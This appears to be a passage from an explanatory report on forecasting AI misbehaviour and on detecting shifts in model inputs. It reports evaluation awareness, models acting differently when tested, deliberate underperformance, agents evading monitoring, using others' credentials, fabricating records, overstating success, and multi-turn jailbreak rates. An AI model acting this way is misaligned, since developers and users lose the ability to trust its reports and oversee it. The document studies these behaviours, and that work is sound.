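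Chance can't explain the difference between these rates. The GPT-5.2 data contain about 200,000 conversations, so a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 would produce about 70 cases, and a rate of 1.7 would produce three or four. Either people's conversations had changed by the time GPT-5.4 came out, or the simulation did not reproduce the conditions in which the model runs in ChatGPT.

To separate these causes, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own period of use, inside the simulation. The total error is then a product of two ratios:

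observed / forecast = (simulated on new conversations / forecast) × (observed / simulated on new conversations)

Suppose the forecast is 10, the simulated rate on new conversations is 12 and the observed rate is 24. The change in conversations then accounts for a factor of 1.2 and the simulated environment for a factor of 2.

Differences between the simulation and ChatGPT caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect match, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that they generated replies with different software from the kind that runs ChatGPT. They have since fixed this, but have not yet shown that the fix improves forecasts for a new release.

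Distribution shift in the inputs therefore mattered less than one might expect, but only about six weeks passed between the last GPT-5.2 conversation in the data and the first GPT-5.4 one. A new feature or a new kind of customer could change the conversations much more. The researchers say their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden expansion of what a model can do.

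The rates often varied more from week to week while the same model was in use than between one model and the next, partly because OpenAI kept changing the instructions it adds to each conversation. The researchers now think they should have used only the most recent conversations, not those from a longer period.

Simulations are still unlikely to reveal very rare failures. The paper gives the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including it. Importance sampling could help, but not if the failure depends on a new ability that was never used in old conversations.

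The audit for unknown kinds of misbehaviour can also miss rare ones. For GPT-5.4, the researchers calculated that it should detect any new kind that occurs more than about once in 35,000 replies, provided it never overlooks a kind that appears at least ten times in the sample. The audit found no new kinds in the real conversations. The same audit, run on simulated GPT-5.1 replies, would have revealed calculator hacking before release, but this is a single success with a fairly common behaviour.

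### Evaluation awareness

Another advantage of old conversations over purpose-written tests is that they don't look like tests. A model that recognises it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, may behave differently, which can distort the result.

Williams and colleagues used three measures of GPT-5.2's ability to tell tests from real use. They gave a separate copy of the model the whole conversation and asked whether the conversation was a test or real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in a test of its behaviour and, separately, for "metagaming", which means reasoning about how someone will check or grade the answer. In the table, alignment tests look for behaviour such as deception or cheating, and capability tests measure skills such as programming and mathematics. The ranges show how results varied across groups of tests.

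| Measure | Real use | Simulated use | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy classifies it as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99–100% | 98.89–100% |
| Reasoning mentions a test of behaviour | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.20–26.80% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.87–76.03% | 0.84–29.06% |

When asked, the model could almost always recognise a test, often from obvious cues such as exam-style questions. But it may not have noticed the tests while it was working. The other two measures come closer to showing whether it did, but they miss anything the model leaves out of its written reasoning.

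The 26.80% figure also combines 15 tests with very different rates. About 6,000 of the roughly 10,000 samples come from one test, in which the model has an opportunity to sabotage safety research. The model's reasoning mentioned a test in 43.68% of those samples, but in none of the samples from eight of the other 14 tests.

Independent researchers had reported similar abilities earlier. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study from the MATS research programme and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which nine models had to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 transcripts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect result scores 1. On ordinary chats, the best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77, and people scored 0.81. The models also mistook real conversations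 for tests too often. According to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026), the company Neo Research found in 2026 that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also recognise tests.

Simulated conversations are harder to pass off as real when the model is an agent. An agent that repairs software may read files, run programs and send requests hundreds of times in one task. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the developers are trying to forecast, so Williams and colleagues used another language model to generate the response to each action. They tried this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees.

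To check how realistic the simulation was, the researchers showed a judge, also a language model, one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. The judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had no help, and 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give, when that model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from the time, past tool responses and read-only network services. But the researchers had tuned the simulation against judges of this kind, and a more capable agent might notice what the judge missed. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2026 that inconsistent tool responses can reveal a simulation even when the task comes from real use.

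### A test that made models look worse

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI found that models behaved worse when they recognised a test. They compared six models in a test with the same models in real use, examining whether agents respect warnings and restrictions that they come across during long tasks.

All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real cases. Infobae, a news site, reports that the real cases came from de-identified Codex logs and that the gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

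The gap seems to depend on what the model infers the test is measuring. According to Infobae, agents respected the warning in 46.1% of all test runs. The figure was 61.3% when their reasoning correctly identified the aim as respecting warnings, and 22.8% when it identified the aim as resisting prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page. An agent that expects such an attack may well treat a genuine warning as part of it and carry on.

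The runs in which the aim was obvious may also have been easier, so these figures alone don't establish the cause. Hsu and Arnesen therefore varied what they told the agents. Telling them only that they were being tested made no significant difference. Telling them the correct aim raised the success rate substantially, and telling them a wrong one lowered it.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The real cases only approximately match the test cases, so the real warnings may have been clearer or easier to obey. The comparison of wheat images from different continents had the same problem. The experiment with different instructions avoids it by using the same test throughout, but it can't show how much of the gap comes from mistaken guesses about the aim. Six models from one company are also a small sample. OpenAI adds that models with better test scores still tended to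 do better in real use, so the test was still somewhat useful for comparing models even though it gave the wrong rate.

A small independent experiment suggests that newer models can react differently. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the pseudonymous author peralice gave two models from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut cheating by Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7% of attempts, but cheating by the older Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and reports the effect for a single task. The added line also hints at what the benchmark measures, so it is not quite the same as telling a model only that it is being tested.

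If both findings hold, evaluation awareness can make a model look worse in one test and better in another, so developers have to measure its effect for each test rather than correct every result by a standard amount. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argues that the company has not done enough of this. Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 states that awareness of being tested influenced a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The report, cheema objects, gives little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

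Even the 43% figure may be too low. Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Anthropic also warns that a model could deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities. It now bases some of its tests on real internal transcripts to make them more realistic.

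### Fixed tests, observation of use and adversarial auditing

OpenAI's December 2026 account of how it measures misbehaviour describes three sources of evidence, each with different gaps.

Fixed tests give every model the same tasks, so developers can compare models and notice when an old problem returns. They cover only known failures, and newer models may detect that a test is artificial even if it seemed realistic to older ones. Tests built from real incidents can still be useful. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that it had paused internal use of a model designed for long tasks after several incidents, then written tests based on the failures. Improving the model's results on these tests also made it behave more safely in use.

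Observing real use can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. In one case, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to include security notifications and switched them off. But users and tasks change, which makes it hard to compare models, and monitoring software may miss some misbehaviour. Safeguards that block an action also prevent developers from learning what the model would have done next. Much of OpenAI's evidence comes from its own researchers, whose work differs from that of most customers.

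Adversarial auditing is a deliberate search for failures. OpenAI gives AI agents a large amount of computing power to find situations in which a model misbehaves. The agents change the task or its surroundings, see how the model responds, and adapt their next attempt. They have found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task and models that fabricated replacement records without telling the user.

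An audit can prove that a failure is possible, but it can't show how often the failure happens in use, because auditors choose situations that are likely to cause trouble. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, a news report on the post, adds that the results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources. An audit that finds nothing may therefore have been too small. Developers also can't reweight the results as they could with importance sampling, because an audit doesn't record how much more often its situations occur in testing than in use. But they can turn each failure it finds into a fixed test, or search old conversations for that failure to estimate how common it is.

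### Single prompts and whole conversations

Many safety tests send a model one harmful request and record whether it refuses. In a paper published on 13 November 2026, Anthropic argued that such tests can be misleading, because people often get harmful information out of a model gradually. Business Standard describes one of the paper's examples, in which a user plans a romance scam but presents it as helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless on its own, and the user's intention becomes clear only from the whole conversation.

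Anthropic recommends having another language model play the user and respond to what the tested model writes. A conversation counts as a failure if any reply in it is inappropriate, which is stricter than grading single replies.

The paper also criticises refusal rates. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that a model refusing every question about suicide would get a perfect score but leave a person in crisis without help. Anthropic therefore wants developers to measure needless refusals as well as harmful answers. It also wants them to check automated graders against human experts, because a grader may pass a harmful answer that includes a warning.

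Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems, tested 15 commercial models with about 30,000 single prompts and more than 1,400 longer conversations in which the attacker adapted to the model's replies. Attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about 18% of the time with single prompts and 73% of the time in conversations. For GPT-5.4, the rate rose from a few per cent to almost 25%. Anthropic's Claude models had among the lowest rates with single prompts and reached 11% to 16% in conversations.

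The models' ranking also differed between single prompts and conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high attack success rate with single prompts but the lowest in conversations, about 8%. A buyer who chose a model by its single-prompt score could therefore have picked one more vulnerable to attacks in conversation. The rates also depended on settings, as switching on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast lowered its 88% rate by more than 40 points. Cisco has a commercial interest in showing that models need protection, and its attackers are not typical users, so these rates don't predict how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

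Deployment simulation lies between the two kinds of test. It keeps the earlier part of a conversation, so it can include a gradual build-up, but the new model writes only one reply and the user never responds to it. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns. That finding may hold for the average user but not for an attacker, who chooses each message according to the model's last reply.

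### Checks by outsiders

Most of this evidence comes from companies studying their own models. Anthropic has acknowledged that companies do a significant part of the work on such tests internally and publish it late or not at all. As a partial remedy, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in the summer of 2025.

Outsiders can't run deployment simulation on private conversations, but they can run it on public ones. WildChat is a collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 between ChatGPT models and people who got free access in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues had three newer models answer 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting rates of misbehaviour differed from those in real use by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons, the WildChat results also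 correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, where guessing would give 50%.

A model's full reasoning helps the grader recognise dishonesty, but outsiders usually can't see it. Without the reasoning, the average error on the categories that depend on it rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, which could be due to chance.

Public conversations are less useful for predicting how agents behave. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports errors about 37 times as large for the six categories most tied to work with tools as for the rest. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations in the paper's sample have no more than two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

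Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models that also appear in a ranking made with Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, the two methods agreed on the order of 53 out of 55 pairs. This agreement is surprising because Petri generates high-stakes situations, while WildChat is mostly everyday chat. Sheahan and Carroll warn that both rankings may largely reflect common faults, such as made-up facts, and reveal little about rare and serious ones. An OpenAI model did the grading and may have graded other OpenAI models too generously. Using a different grader hardly changed the order, but that grader was also from OpenAI.

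Transluce, an independent research organisation, measured misbehaviour directly in 8,600 real sessions with programming agents, taken from a public collection and from its own staff's work (Zhang, 2026, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*). Agents seriously overstated their success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. Some added code to a project's main version without permission, and some falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

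These rates are per session and the ChatGPT rates are per reply, so they can't be compared directly. They also describe agents already in use and don't test a forecast. To test one, an outsider would need to know how often the model misbehaves across the developer's own traffic. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers publish their forecasts and the later results in the reports that accompany new models. Readers could then see how often the forecasts were right, although they would still be relying on the developer's counts.

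## Can a system tell when it has left the conditions it was tested in?

A forecast made before release holds only while the conditions of use stay close to those in the test. After release, developers can check this with software that monitors inputs as they arrive. Developers rarely have the correct answers, called labels, straight away, so most monitors work without them.

A monitor can have two tasks, one of which is to flag a single unfamiliar input. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes how chest X-rays can end up among an eye clinic's retinal photographs, where a diagnostic model may still give each X-ray a probability of disease.

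The other task is to notice when the inputs as a whole have changed. The delivery firm that did 30% of its driving at night needed this kind of monitor. The test set already contained 100 night images, but such images had become 30 times as common. This kind of monitor can miss a single stray X-ray among 10,000 retina photographs, because one image barely changes their overall statistics.

### Scores for a single input

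Out-of-distribution detection gives each input a score and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. Most scores measure confidence, distance or density.

A confidence score is the highest probability that the model assigns to any answer, and a low value raises the alarm. A distance score compares the network's internal numbers for the input, called features, with those of the training examples. The usual choice is the Mahalanobis distance,

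√( (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) )

where h is the input's features, μ is the centre of the nearest class and Σ describes how the features vary in the training data. In effect, it counts in standard deviations. A shift of 3 units counts as 3 in a feature with a standard deviation of 1, but only as 0.3 in one with a standard deviation of 10. A density score is the probability density p(x) that a separate model of the training data assigns to the input. Distance and density can thus serve as monitors as well as ways to draw an envelope.

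Researchers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, then count how many unfamiliar ones pass. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that, with a plain confidence score for CIFAR-100, 51% to 62% of the images from each of six unfamiliar collections passed. The four collections meant to be very different from CIFAR-100 were no easier to detect than the two similar ones.

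### Why confidence is a poor warning

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that confidence scores measure how clearly one known answer beats the others, not how unfamiliar the input is. A classifier for cats and dogs can be confident that an aeroplane is a dog if the aeroplane has a feature that separates dogs from cats. A familiar photograph that shows two known objects gets low confidence because two answers fit. Across 14 ImageNet models, confidence-type scores failed to flag more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

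In *Trust Issues* (2020), Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà trained models on medical records to predict from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care whether the patient would die in hospital. They left out one group of patients at a time, such as emergency admissions or people with epilepsy, from the training data and checked whether the models were less certain about that group. In the data from a Boston hospital, the models were clearly less certain only about newborns.

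For emergency admissions, the uncertainty scores were barely better than guessing, so doctors would have had no warning that the models' predictions of death were worse for these patients. The AUC (the measure used for the sepsis models) was 0.71 to 0.74, against about 0.85 for most models on ordinary test patients.

The researchers also multiplied one measurement at a time by up to 10,000, as a faulty device or a typing error might. Most models became more confident. If a measurement normally changes the score that the model converts into a probability by 1, multiplying the measurement by 1,000 changes the score by 1,000, and the probability becomes almost exactly 0 or 1. Two simple models of the training data detected these errors, and so would a check that each value is within its possible range.

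Unfamiliar inputs don't always cause mistakes, however. When Ulmer and colleagues replaced the Boston data with records from many other US hospitals, the simple data models were best at distinguishing the two collections, but the predictions of death were about as good on both. An alarm triggered by this difference would have wrongly suggested that the predictions had become less reliable.

### Why distance and density fail

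A distance score can only use features that the network has learned. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to separate cats from dogs, so the two had similar features. The Mahalanobis distance, one such score, distinguished dogs from familiar images with an AUC of 0.537, where guessing gives 0.5.

Even if some features are useful, engineers don't know in advance which ones. When Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images to help select features, the AUC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the features that worked best for one unfamiliar collection made detection worse on others.

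Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found a more specific weakness in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*. They trained skin-lesion classifiers on photographs without pen marks, then tested whether 40 detection methods could flag photographs that had them. The AUC of the Mahalanobis distance was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink. The name refers to an experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white often overlooked a person in a black gorilla suit.

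Most of the 40 methods were worse at detecting marks whose colours were unlike those of the lesions. To rule out other differences between the photographs, the researchers recoloured the printed colour charts in some of them, and the effect remained. They suggest that ink colour shifts the features in directions that already vary widely in the training data, and the Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to those directions. The missed marks mattered because purple ink lowered the classifier's accuracy by 20 points and black ink by 9.

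The AUC fell by an average of 7.1 points for methods based on features and 1.5 points for those based on confidence. The smaller drop doesn't make confidence methods the better choice, because none of the 13 had an AUC above 0.77 on the colour charts, while the best feature method reached 0.97. All these figures are for each method's best settings, which engineers could not identify until they had seen the unfamiliar images.

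Density can fail even with a perfect model of the familiar data. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar and unfamiliar values follow normal distributions with means of 0 and 2, respectively, and a standard deviation of 1. The values 2 and −2 have the same density under the familiar distribution, although 2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar. Scoring by density gives an AUC of about 0.86. Treating higher values as more suspicious gives 0.92, but engineers would have to know that the unfamiliar values are on the high side.

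In many dimensions, the point of highest probability density can lie where no data occur. If a record consists of 1,000 independent values from a standard normal distribution, nearly every record is about 32 units from the centre. The density at the centre is about 10²¹⁷ times as high as at that distance, so a density score would give its highest familiarity rating to a record of 1,000 zeros.

Li and colleagues also tested common remedies. Larger networks trained on more data helped, but slowly. Training a network to give low confidence to unrelated images improved detection in most tests, but it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images. In another experiment, a network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as training examples for an extra class meant to cover everything else. It then put bottles and cans in the extra class,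 but not hamsters and mice.

### Why most alarms are false

A detector far better than these can still give mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of them while raising a false alarm on 5% of familiar inputs. Among 10,000 inputs:

| | Inputs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 95 |
| Familiar | 9,900 | 495 |
| All | 10,000 | 590 |

Of the 590 alarms, 95 are correct, or about 16%. The confidence score for CIFAR-100 catches 38% to 49% of unfamiliar images at the same false-alarm rate, so 7% to 9% of its alarms would be correct. If one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, 2% of even the better detector's alarms are correct.

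When 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, half the alarms would be correct only if the false-alarm rate fell to just under 1% and the catch rate did not drop. The AUC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on the relative numbers of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Developers therefore need to estimate how common unfamiliar inputs are before they can tell how useful a detector will be.

### Noticing that a stream has changed

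A monitor that watches a stream of inputs can average over many of them, so it can detect changes too small to notice in any single input. A two-sample test compares a batch of recent inputs with a batch from the test set and calculates how likely a difference at least that large would be if both came from the same distribution.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for a single quantity, such as the pedestrian detector's confidence. For every value t, it compares the share of each batch that is at or below t, and takes the largest gap:

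D = max over t of | F_test(t) − F_recent(t) |

With 1,000 independent images in each batch, a gap above about 6.1 percentage points would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. If 20% of the test images had a confidence below 0.80 and 27% of this week's images do, the 7-point gap triggers an alarm.

With 100,000 images in each batch, the limit falls to about 0.6 points, so harmless changes also trigger alarms. Even if nothing changes, a weekly test at the 5% level gives two or three false alarms a year, and testing 14 independent measurements separately at that level gives at least one about half the time. False alarms are more common still when the images are neighbouring video frames, because these are not independent.

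*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) tests for a drop in accuracy rather than for any change in the data. An ordinary two-sample test often raises no alarm on a small batch because the batch contains too little evidence, and a user may take this as a sign that the model is still reliable. The filter instead assumes that the model has become too inaccurate unless the data show otherwise.

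### How the suitability filter works

The filter is for someone who wants to use a finished classifier on new data and has no labels for them.

1. The developer sets aside some labelled cases that were not used to train or test the classifier. For each case, software computes 12 signals from the classifier's output, such as the highest probability, the gap between the top two probabilities and how evenly the probability is spread over the answers.
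2. The developer fits a logistic regression, a simple formula that converts the 12 signals into a probability that the classifier's answer is correct.
3. The software applies this formula to the test set and to the user's unlabelled data. The average probability in each set is an estimate of the classifier's accuracy there.
4. Welch's t-test, a standard comparison of two averages, shows whether the user's average is reliably above the test average minus a permitted drop m. If so, the filter returns "suitable", and otherwise "inconclusive".

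The test statistic is

t = (user average − test average + m) / √( s²_user / n_user + s²_test / n_test )

where s² is the variance of the probabilities in each set and n is the number of cases. Suppose the averages are 0.89 for 1,000 user images and 0.90 for 10,000 test images, the standard deviations are both 0.2, and the user accepts a drop of 3 points. Then t is about 3.0, above the limit of roughly 1.65 for a 5% error rate, and the filter returns "suitable". With only 100 user images, t is about 1.0 and the result is "inconclusive".

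Pouget and colleagues tested the filter on three collections from WILDS, including the satellite images on which accuracy fell over time. They set it to allow no drop in accuracy. In nearly 29,000 experiments with satellite images, the filter never returned "suitable" when the true accuracy was more than 3 points below the test accuracy. It returned "suitable" in over 80% of cases when the true accuracy was more than 3 points above, and always when it was more than 6 points above. Between 3 points below and 6 points above, it made some mistakes of both kinds, approving some drops in accuracy and rejecting some cases without one.

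The experiments provide less evidence than the same number of independent experiments would, because they reuse 46 batches of user data and three classifiers that differ only in their random seed. On the batches from later years or new places, 91.9% of the filter's decisions were correct. But nearly three-quarters of those comparisons involved a real drop, so a filter that always returned "inconclusive" would have been correct about that often.

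The error rate of the t-test carries over to the classifier's true accuracy only if the estimated probabilities of being correct are calibrated on the user's data as well as on the test data. Pouget and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible without this, and they recommend regularly labelling a small sample of user data to measure the error. If the formula overestimates accuracy by 5 points on user data and by nothing on test data, the permitted drop of 3 points becomes

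m′ = 0.03 + 0 − 0.05 = −0.02

With this correction, the user's average would have to be 2 points above the test average, so the filter would no longer return "suitable" in the example. But estimating the overestimate from 100 labelled images gives a standard error of almost 4 points, more than the permitted drop. The experiments did not use this correction.

The filter also relies on users supplying honest, representative data. Its accuracy estimate is an average, so it can hide failures in a small group, such as night images.

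### What unlabelled inputs cannot reveal

In a pure concept shift, the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes but the distribution of inputs does not. This would happen if the bank's applicants stopped repaying in a recession but their files looked the same. Confidence scores, distances, densities and suitability signals depend only on the input and the model, so their distributions don't change either. If the filter returned "suitable" for 95% of batches before the recession, it will still return it for 95% during the recession, whatever happens to the model's accuracy.

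Therefore, no monitor can detect such a shift from unlabelled inputs. Pouget and colleagues limit their claims to covariate shift, so they do not cover label shift either. Methods that use outcomes, such as adaptive conformal prediction, can respond to all these changes, but only once the outcomes are known.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs has its own limit, because the training data contain no examples of them. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines whether an algorithm can learn the task from familiar data alone. The task is learnable if, as the training data grow, the algorithm's error approaches the lowest possible error for every kind of unfamiliar data under consideration.

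*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of their earlier work, proves that learning to detect unfamiliar data is impossible without restrictions on the data. One reason is that familiar and unfamiliar data can overlap. If a low sun appears in some familiar images and some unfamiliar ones, the best decision depends on how often it appears in the unfamiliar ones, which can't be learned from the familiar ones.

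In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove that detection can remain unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar conditions don't overlap. For example, familiar and unfamiliar temperatures could alternate in bands narrower than the gap between any two recordings, so no finite set of recordings would reveal the pattern.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs becomes learnable if every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance τ from every familiar one. The monitor can then accept anything within τ of a recording and flag the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as recordings accumulate. Garov and Chaudhuri show that detection is also learnable when the distributions are sufficiently smooth and do not overlap.

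This may take an impractical amount of data. If temperature spans 40 degrees and τ is 1 degree, recordings in each of 40 one-degree intervals are enough. With ten variables like this, there are about 10¹⁶ combinations of intervals, though real data may occupy only a few of them.

Garov and Chaudhuri think that current methods work reasonably well in practice because real data have helpful properties of this kind. Li and colleagues are more pessimistic. They found that confidence scores for ImageNet classifiers did no better than chance at flagging pictures of striped textures, even though a person can easily tell these from photographs of objects, so separation alone isn't enough. Fang and colleagues conclude that no single detector will work everywhere, so anyone who claims that a monitor works has to specify which unfamiliar inputs it covers.

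### The monitor's own envelope

Engineers need to test a monitor in the conditions where it has to raise an alarm. Suppose they have validated a pedestrian detector only in clear daylight. If they test its monitor on the same kind of images, they learn how often it gives a false alarm but not whether it detects fog, dusk or a dirty lens.

In *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (2022), Sicking, Akila and colleagues recommend giving an uncertainty estimator its own operational design domain (ODD), which is often wider than the model's. They suggest that engineers describe this ODD in two ways, by setting limits on named conditions, such as the amount of light, and by separately collecting scenes that should be inside the ODD, outside it or on its border. If a scene ends up on the wrong side of the limits, either the limits are wrong or the engineers have left out a condition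 that matters.

The monitor's purpose affects which tests it needs. If it just collects information for later improvements, its uncertainty estimates may only need to be accurate on average. If it can make a car brake, the estimates have to be accurate in individual critical scenes, and a slight tendency to overestimate uncertainty may be a useful safety margin.

The wider envelope also has a boundary, and there is no evidence of how well the monitor works beyond it. Simple checks can cover part of the remaining space because they don't depend on training data. For example, an altitude limit works as well at 60,000 feet as at 20,000, provided the altimeter is correct.

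### What to do after an alarm

The simplest response is to abstain, as the helicopter weight estimator does when it marks its output as invalid. A system that abstains gives fewer answers. In the earlier calibration example, the pedestrian detector was right on 76.8% of 1,000 images. If it answered only when its confidence was 0.95, it would be right on 93% of the 400 images it answered but would leave the other 600 unanswered. A moving car can't stop making decisions, so something else has to take over when the detector abstains.

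A person can take over if there is enough time. Sicking and colleagues give the example of a factory where a model inspects products and an expert checks those for which the model's prediction is uncertain. If each check took one minute, the 590 alarms per 10,000 inputs in the earlier example would take almost ten hours to check, including more than eight hours on false alarms. People may also stop paying attention when most alarms are false. In a car, the person may have only seconds to take over, and the operator in the Tempe crash was looking down.

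A simpler system can respond faster. A car might slow down and rely on radar, or an aircraft component might use a conventional formula for takeoffs below sea level. The simpler system usually performs less well in ordinary conditions, so switching to it on a false alarm tends to reduce performance. It also needs its own validation in the conditions the model can't handle, and it gives no protection if it depends on the same broken sensor.

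After an alarm about a whole stream of inputs, the developers need to label new data and validate the model again. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 600 independent labelled images are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is at most 5 percentage points above the measured rate. If the measured rate is too high, the developers also have to retrain the model and test it on more images. Until they finish, they have to either restrict the system or accept an unknown risk.

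### Legal duties in the EU and the United States

The EU's AI Act (2024) sets requirements for data, robustness and monitoring in systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must also account for the geographical, behavioural and functional setting in which the system will operate. This nearly requires the validation envelope to contain the operational design domain (ODD), but the article sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently".

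Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life, and developers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in its surroundings, for example through backup and fail-safe plans. The article also calls for measures against inputs designed to cause mistakes.

Article 72 requires developers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. Monitoring unlabelled data alone would probably not be enough, because it can't reveal a concept shift.

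These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as credit and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

In December 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalised guidance on planned changes to medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation for a significant change to a device. Under the guidance, it can instead include a "predetermined change control plan" in its original application. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those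 changes without applying again.

For example, the maker of a model that detects eye disease could plan to support a new type of camera, choosing the test data and setting the required accuracy in advance. The maker can then respond faster to changes it foresaw. If monitoring reveals a problem the plan does not cover, the maker will generally need to submit a new application for any significant repair to the model. The guidance is not legally binding, but the plan becomes part of the device's authorisation once the FDA accepts it.
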